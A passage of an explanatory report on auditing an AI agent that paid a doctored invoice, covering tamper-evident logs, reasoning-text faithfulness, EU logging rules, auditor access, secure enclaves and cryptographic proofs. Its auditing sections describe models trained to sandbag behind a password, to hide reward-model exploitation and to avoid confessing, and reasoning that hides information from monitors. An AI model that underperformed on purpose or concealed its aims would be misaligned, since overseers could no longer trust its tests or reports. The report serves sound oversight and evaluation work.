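A second log, which the scaffold could not write to, worked much better. It recorded the traffic between scaffold and model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 false records. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs.

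The researchers also built a scaffold that changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic also showed a pass. But the second log had also recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the wholesaler's scaffold had shown the model a doctored supplier record, the accounting software's own history could expose it.

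These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest, since a developer that ran both logs could falsify both. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which matched the second log exactly. That check is available when a developer rents its model from another company. A developer that runs its own model could instead send the wholesaler a hash of the reasoning text as each run ends. The wholesaler couldn't read the text but could later check that nobody had rewritten it.

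### Comparing with other people's records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an auditor can check an agent's log against outside records. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor compares the agent's log with the records of a server that logs approvals and a gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete record has no matching approval, so the firm's claim is false.

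Elsewhere in the case, the gateway shows four emails with attachments, but the agent's log has only three. This doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. The wholesaler should therefore give its agent a separate bank login.

Zhao also proves that refuting such a claim is easier than confirming it. One reliable exception is enough to refute it, while confirmation needs evidence that would have revealed any violation. For the wholesaler, the useful outside records would be these:

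| Holder | What it can expose | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | A payment missing from the agent log, or one that never happened | Why the agent paid |
| Email provider | A logged PDF that differs from the one that arrived | Whether the agent read the bank details |
| Separate model provider | Missing or rewritten reasoning text | What the tools did with the model's requests |
| Cloud host | Computing activity at a time when the log has no runs | Usually, the contents of a run |

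A gap in numbered entries, such as a jump from step 16 to step 18, is another clue that someone has removed a step or the software has lost it. But there will be no gap if the scaffold drops an event before numbering it, or if the developer renumbers the steps before lodging a root. Numbers issued by an outsider are harder to fake. If the bank numbered every request from the agent's login and returned the number with its reply, a missing number 17 would point to a specific request that the bank could look up.

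These copies reduce privacy, since more companies hold details of what the agent did. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim. For a payment, that might be the account, the amount, the time and a reference number.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

Investigators will often read the reasoning text first, but even if it is unaltered, it may not reflect why the agent paid. The model may have settled on an action and then produced a justification. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as one cause of unfaithful reasoning text. It also lists text that helps the model compute an answer without describing the computation, and text that carries information in a hidden code.

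The same paper found in November 2026 that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently. Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its frontier safety reports, though it has studied faithfulness in separate research. Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence, and the paper cites an external evaluation of 18 frontier models.

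A good faithfulness score in one setting may not carry over to another. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness depends on how and where a cue reaches the model. The wholesaler's agent took its decisive cue from a PDF, so tests that put cues in the user's message may be a poor guide to its behavior. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes open-weight models whose final answers diverge from their reasoning text. A log that keeps only the agent's final message could therefore lose an admission that appeared in the reasoning.

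Reasoning text can help catch misbehaviour even when it only partly explains the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats whether the text helps monitors and whether it reflects the cause as separate questions. It cites a paper reporting that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning. Paying an invoice is probably too easy for a current model to need written reasoning, so it would offer little of that protection.

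Investigators who use AI to read logs also risk having it misjudge the evidence. In the Dai experiments, the three AI reviewers overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. One reviewer was asked what had happened in 14 cases where the log contained a sentence the model had never written, and each time it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report.

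A better approach is to test the reasons the agent gave. The wholesaler's agent wrote that the supplier was known and the amount matched the purchase order. The expert could rerun the case 50 times with a matching amount and 50 times with one that doesn't match. If the agent paid about equally often in both sets, the amount probably had little to do with its decision, even though the agent cited it.

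### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and an agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices is probably not one. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides a consolidated text of the Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

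Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so a log held by another company could fall outside both duties. None of the three articles requires hashes or an outside copy.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

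Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. Its 2025 draft, summarised in *EU AI Act* (2025) by the German engineering association VDE, covers errors, retries, fallbacks, human interventions and access to logs, but imposes no fixed format. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that following the European standard would create a presumption of compliance with the Act. According to Zhao, in late September 2026 the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval.

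The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft specifically for AI agents. Zhao reports that its September 2026 version requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, which include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the wholesaler's agent asked to make a payment, without recording the account it asked to pay. The wholesaler would do better to have its contract with the developer require logs to include the account number and the other fields it needs.

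## Examining model internals without handing over the weights

The log of the wholesaler's payment shows which PDF the model received and what it did next, but not how the model processed the line with the new bank details. To study that, an expert has to run the model on the invoice again and examine its internals as it runs. The expert doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the model can stay on a machine that the developer trusts and that releases only the results.

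Developers have good reason to refuse to give outsiders copies of their models. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta shared LLaMA with approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

An expert with access to the internals can train a probe, a small detector for a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany lying. They can steer the model by changing its activations during a run to see how the answer changes. They can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own examples, which sometimes brings out behaviour that questions alone miss.

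### Three places to work

A remote research interface lets the expert study the model from their own office while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They might send the thief's invoice to those servers and ask for the activations at a particular layer (one of the successive stages of computation in the model), or send training examples and then question the version fine-tuned on them.

Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients returned to an outsider could be used to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. One way to reduce this risk is to return less data. When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, processes an invoice of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), its 80 layers output about 1.3 billion activation values. A probe on the developer's server could reduce these to 2,000 scores, one for each token, and the expert would still see whether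 the bank details stood out.

The developer, however, would see every invoice and probe. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the patterns in evaluators' queries and restrict each connection to a defined task. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they require the expert to explain the tests in advance. The expert also has to trust that the answers come from the model that made the payment.

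On the developer's premises, the expert can run analyses on the full weights, read sensitive documents in a supervised room and question the engineers. Escorts and a ban on wireless devices make it hard to carry files out, so information is most likely to leak through what people remember. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer owns the machines and supplies the escorts, and its engineers hear every question, so it would probably work out the expert's theory within days.

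Working at the developer's offices doesn't guarantee access, either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers from the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

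In a supervised cloud workspace, the developer puts the model in a locked account at a cloud company, and the expert installs their own tools there. Nobody can export files, and a supervisor checks results before releasing them. The expert gets much of the freedom of on-site work and can work there for months. But the workspace holds another copy of the weights to protect, and one wrong storage setting or stolen password could expose it.

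How much the developer learns about the expert's tests depends on who runs the account. A developer that runs it can read every command. If a neutral administrator runs it and keeps the session records, the developer might see only the released results and the computing bill, though a sudden jump in the bill would suggest that the expert had started fine-tuning. Secure enclaves could in principle hide the tests from the administrator too.

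### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks in an "Access–Risk Matrix". They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. The table gives most of their ratings. A dash means they saw no link between the access and the risk.

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
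|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| System prompt and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
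| Tools and scaffold | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't measure how likely the harm is. This is why querying a model scores higher for bypassing safeguards than reading its internals, even though someone who can read the internals can usually query the model too.

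The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They cover only dangers to the developer and the public, not the danger that the developer learns an evaluator's tests. Some of the recommended controls, such as reviewing queries, increase that danger. The study also does not cover access by regulators or law enforcement, who may have legal powers that an evaluator lacks.

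Permission to change the internals, which includes fine-tuning, gets the most "High" ratings. Much of that risk depends on where the changed model goes. If the wholesaler's expert fine-tunes a copy on an isolated machine and the administrator deletes that copy afterwards, the changes can't reach customers. Someone could still steal the copy, so it needs the same protection as the original.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. They suggest Level 1, which offers black-box access and minimal information, for minor updates or low-risk models. Level 2 adds grey-box access and more documents, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. Level 3 offers white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest increases in capability or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on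 the evaluation. They match the levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a developer could sometimes comply with the Code by offering only Level 1.

These packages don't suit the wholesaler's case very well. The system prompt and the list of the agent's tools count as minimal information, but the design of the scaffold counts as comprehensive information. An expert with Level 2 access could therefore fine-tune the model but might never learn how the approval check works. The wholesaler would do better to negotiate item by item, and to start by asking for full details of the scaffold and only black-box access to the model.

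### A price on every query

Even black-box access is of little use to an expert who can't afford it. In 2024 the New York Times wanted to inspect OpenAI's models for its copyright case. OpenAI capped the number of queries and wanted to charge retail prices for any beyond the cap, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), which summarises an Ars Technica article.

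The court directed OpenAI to provide "one week of free searches", and the inspection went ahead on those terms. Daily News (2025) and the other publishers described the outcome in a March 2025 letter to the judge.

A cap on the number of runs can determine whether an inspection finds a flaw. With the 60 runs per invoice planned for the review room, the wholesaler's expert would very probably catch an agent that pays a thief one time in twenty. With only ten runs, the chance falls to 40 percent. A developer that sets both the cap and the price could make such a flaw easy to miss without refusing any requests.

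If an order grants a week of free access without setting the speed, the number of possible queries can vary widely. A week allows about 600,000 queries at one per second, but only about 10,000 at one per minute. The order should therefore specify the speed of the connection as well as the number of days, and extend the time if the service goes down.

The order should also name every model. In their letter, the publishers complain that their inspection excluded Deucalion, a version of OpenAI's GPT that Microsoft had fine-tuned and used in its Copilot chatbot. They wanted to measure how much of their journalism the model had memorised, but Microsoft refused, arguing that Deucalion was irrelevant because users reached it only through other layers of software. An agent developer could make the same argument about almost any model inside a scaffold. The argument would be weak in the wholesaler's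 case, because the model's reading of the PDF triggered the payment.

### What deeper access buys

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries or more computing power. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks and varied all three resources, using probe size as the measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the outputs already contain what the auditor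 needs.

The manipulation task is closer to the worry about remote interfaces. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the swaps. The probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Its score rose to about 0.69 on average as it gained access to the model's raw score and then its internal layers. The layer closest to the input helped even when the probe already had access to the later ones, probably because it retained details of the input that those layers had lost.

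The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes given 3,000 conversations but no internal layers scored 0.90. They scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that same layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer could therefore provide most of the benefit of white-box access on this task by sharing a single layer.

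But these probes were trained on models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lies, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes picked up details specific to the training examples.

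Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor and a developer can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, if the wholesaler wants to know how often the agent pays doctored invoices, it could accept black-box access in return for thousands of free runs. It shouldn't do so if it suspects the developer of swapping answers. The exchange rates are rough because the fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same access.

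### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers have also tested auditors by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models (the automated scorers developers use in training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

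Three of the four teams found it. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The team that failed could only query the model through an interface, without the weights or the training data. The experiment can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. An auditor negotiating with a developer should ask for both, and might give up the weights first.

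The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder version. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract false accusations.

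A blue team of about the same size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the team struggled to tell which warnings to believe.

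The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and this time it got two out of five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

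On this basis, Taylor and colleagues distinguish between removing sandbagging and detecting it. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do may only need to remove the sandbagging, and can fine-tune every model as a precaution. A court that has to decide whether a developer cheated needs to detect it, which is harder.

The game had only one blue team, and the models behaved more simply than a model that reasons about when to underperform. But the red team trained the behaviour into the models directly, as a dishonest developer might. The blue team missed one sandbagging model even in a practice round where the red team made little effort.

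For a larger test in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

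| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the target's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

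The three best tools were all black-box. Without a second model to write varied prompts, their techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The tools require more than a standard chat window, so an agreement for black-box access should list them.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

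The auditing model was part of the problem. Some tools produced good evidence, but the model used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess. The model was Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model or a human specialist might get more from the same tools.

Later results are more mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for medical use and had another AI model look for them. All three white-box tools helped uncover racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Black-box success closely tracked how often a model put its bias into words, so black-box tests may miss bias in a model that rarely does this, which is the kind of model a developer with something to hide would want.

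*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 AuditBench models really behaved as described. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, did. Only seven passed. Qwen3-14B is much smaller than the Llama model behind the success rates above, so the result doesn't directly undermine those rates, but it does show that an auditor can "fail" because there is little to find. The study's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven, which is further evidence that permission to fine-tune is valuable.

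Researchers planted the behaviour in all of these experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success with planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally in training. The wholesaler's agent's mistake probably arose naturally, since nobody trained it to pay thieves, and it may not correspond to a clear pattern in the activations.

### Where to start

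There are good reasons to give every auditor at least black-box access, as Cen and Alur propose. Black-box access exposes few of the developer's secrets, works on models of any design, and tests the behaviour that customers encounter. The fairness results support this proposal, as does AuditBench, where the best tools did not need access to model internals.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and chooses them based on their own assumptions. They may also mistake the cause of what they see. Suppose the agent pays most doctored invoices from long-standing suppliers and few from new ones. The expert might conclude that it trusts familiar names, when it is responding to a layout that those suppliers share. A more worrying example comes from the UK game, where the sandbaggers that had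 learned to imitate a weaker model's answers were especially hard to catch from their outputs.

The two positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other describes what a thorough audit needs. Cen co-wrote both the paper arguing for the minimum and the one measuring the benefits of going further. But in negotiation, a developer may treat the minimum as all it has to provide. A rule that guarantees black-box access should therefore also specify what entitles an auditor to more, such as a serious incident, a result that outputs can't explain, or signs that the developer has swapped models.

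The experiments also suggest an order for the expert's requests. In the payment case, the expert would start with a few thousand free runs, the log and the scaffold details. If the agent paid the thief's invoice on the day of the theft but refuses it in every rerun, the expert should ask for records of the model's training since then and permission to fine-tune a disposable copy. The expert would ask for activations from one or two layers only after that, to test a specific suspicion. Full access to the weights is the most dangerous to grant, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would settle the matter alone.

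In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of its weights would find. An expert who finds nothing should therefore report the methods used, the hours spent and the model version examined, rather than certify that the model has no hidden behaviour.

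## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

An expert who tests the wholesaler's agent on the developer's servers reveals every doctored invoice to the developer, who could then train the model to pass the test. The expert could keep the invoices secret by running the model on their own machine, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator needs to know exactly which model version it is testing, which the developer may not want to disclose. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch the evaluation.

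Some argue that most proposals protect only the developer. For example, Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors white-box access while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can also see the tests. Some developers promise not to store certain customers' queries, but an evaluator may have no way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

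Keeping an evaluator's methods secret can also make an evaluation worse. After an early audit by the evaluator now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and his co-authors reply that a developer can instead give evaluators more information about the model. The wholesaler's expert could also discuss methods with the developer's engineers and keep only the invoices secret.

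### What an enclave can prove

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave gives a customer two guarantees against the company that runs the computer.

One benefit of a secure enclave is privacy. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the server and read that memory would find only encrypted data.

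The other guarantee is that the operator cannot secretly run a different program. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the hashes to produce a statement called an attestation.

Before sending any invoices, the expert would check that the attestation's signature comes from a genuine chip and that its hashes match the software both sides agreed on. The attestation should also contain a random number the expert has just supplied, to rule out a copy of an old one. A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, so the expert also needs the source code and a build process that gives the same result every time. Anyone can then build the program and compare its hash with the one in the attestation.

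### A test that neither side can read

These guarantees protect one customer from a computer company. Trask and his co-authors extend them to two parties that don't trust each other. In the payment case, the procedure would go like this:

1. Agree on the code. The developer supplies the code that runs the model, and the expert supplies the code that feeds it invoices and counts payments. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the invoices so that the two programs fit together.
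2. Start the enclave. Either side can rent the machine. The only extra power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Check the attestation. Each side does this for itself.
4. Load the secrets. The developer sends the weights and the expert sends the invoices, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. Approve and run. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved.
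6. Release the result. It goes to whichever side the agreement names, and the enclave shuts down.

Because the code may contain trade secrets, each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't leak the invoices.

But the list doesn't restrict what the hidden code computes. A dishonest developer could use only permitted operations to build a hidden rule that refuses every invoice with new bank details. The agent would pass the test, and the developer could still give customers a version without the rule that pays thieves, unless the expert could also confirm that customers are served by the same code.

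### OpenMined's pilots

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that handles the approvals in these evaluations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a simple early use, without an enclave, at the French video site Dailymotion in 2023. Dailymotion put records of its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers fake data for developing their code. After reviewing the code, Dailymotion let it run on the real records. The researchers learned that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, but they never saw the records.

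That method would suit agent logs. The wholesaler's expert could write a program that counts how often an agent changed a supplier's bank details and then paid the new account, and run it on two million logs without reading any of them. But Dailymotion supplied the data and could refuse any question, and a developer with the same control could omit the worst logs or reject the program. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a similar demonstration with the research group EleutherAI on a non-public training dataset.

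OpenMined first tried an enclave evaluation of an AI model in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the government's test data. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

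Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. Neither side was fully protected, because the evaluator could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

In 2026 the partners used real secrets in an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model supplied by Google DeepMind. The evaluator AVERI tested it on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. MLCommons, a benchmark organisation, held these prompts in a reserve set that no model had ever processed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, so the test also used real government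 data.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its run, and it gave Google a confidential report. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), nobody published a safety score, and AVERI took no payment. The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of its own chips. The partners spent most of their effort on legal agreements and code review, and did not give a total cost in dollars.

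The design was also simplified in three ways. Gemini's code relied on proprietary components, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the list of permitted operations. If outsiders rebuilt the enclave's operating system, they would not get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't work together against the customer. In the pilots described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, the party from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts. The paper, written for Google, says that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Nothing suggests that Google looked, but "cannot" is a little too strong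 when Google itself vouches for the enclave. Using another company's cloud would reassure the evaluators, but it would place Google's weights on a competitor's machines.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips. OpenMined warned in a 2024 report that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. The US standards agency NIST is now working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

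### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He shows her one, hides both behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows her one again. She says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which colour each ball is.

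Cryptographic proofs about an AI model can keep its weights hidden. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists accuracy, fairness and correct computation of an answer as properties that a developer can prove on a given test dataset. The developer of the wholesaler's model would first publish a commitment to the weights. It could later prove that the committed model produced the payment order when given the thief's invoice and the original settings. It could also prove that the model refused 48 of 50 doctored invoices. The wholesaler could check either proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chipmaker.

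These proofs are expensive because the developer has to turn every step of the computation into equations. Even division takes some work. To prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer shows that there is a remainder *r* for which

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

When 7 divided by 2 is rounded up to 4, both sides equal 16 and the remainder is 0. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic steps for each word it generates.

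The division method comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), which proved facts about how small models were trained. Its largest tests used MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the Llama model in the sandbagging game. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

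Whole audits were fairly cheap at this scale. Estimating a film's position in a recommender's rankings to within one percentage point cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images for copyrighted pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change, cost $8,456. The team contrasts this with the $13 million average for a financial audit of a large American company, but the comparison makes the result seem more impressive than it is because the film recommender is small.

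The method hides the weights and the training data but reveals the architecture, and it can't detect tampering with the data before training. It also gives the evaluator no secrecy, because the developer receives and runs the audit program.

Cryptographic proofs were still hard to apply to large models in 2026. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work to extend proofs of training beyond "toy training workloads". One system it covers proves that a company trained a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, under fairness constraints.

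*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks on demand, sampling for a heavy, continuous flow of checks, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. A dispute over one payment calls for an occasional check, and the proof need not cover the whole model. The developer's PDF filter is probably small enough for a zero-knowledge proof. If the developer had committed to the filter and its threshold before the theft, it could prove that the thief's PDF scored below the threshold without revealing the threshold, which could help another thief.

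### Tying the tested model to the one in use

A test in an enclave is of little use to the wholesaler if the developer then serves customers a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to link the test to the model being served. During the audit, the enclave hashes the weights, the audit code and the test data, and publishes an attestation that links those hashes to the score. To serve customers, the developer loads its model into another enclave, which hashes the weights again and starts only if they match the audited model. This enclave attaches an attestation to each answer, covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

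If the wholesaler's agent had saved these attestations in its log, the expert could confirm that the audited model wrote the payment order. But the method doesn't cover a model that the developer serves outside an enclave, or a scaffold that changes the account number after the model answers.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud because the enclaves there did not support graphics chips. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, this cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. Ordinary processors without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much, and the enclave multiplied that by another 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times, which leaves out the enclave.

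| | Schnabl and colleagues | Gemini pilots | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Enclave | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Small image classifiers and a film recommender |
| Hides the tests from the developer | Yes | Yes, if Google's attestation is sound | No |
| Whom the parties must trust | Amazon | Google and the chipmakers | No chipmaker or cloud company |
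| Cost | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip | Less than 5% extra computing, by Nvidia's figures | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |

Even at the prototype's prices, the 3,000 test runs planned for the review room would cost only about $174 if each produced 1,000 tokens. Speed is the bigger obstacle, because one machine producing 1.84 tokens a second would need almost 19 days to finish them.

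The prototype also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory. Schnabl and colleagues propose a further attestation that the compressed model came from the full one, so that a developer could audit the compressed model and serve the full one. This would weaken the guarantee because the two can behave differently. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the full one 58.9 percent, though other differences in the setup explain part of the gap.

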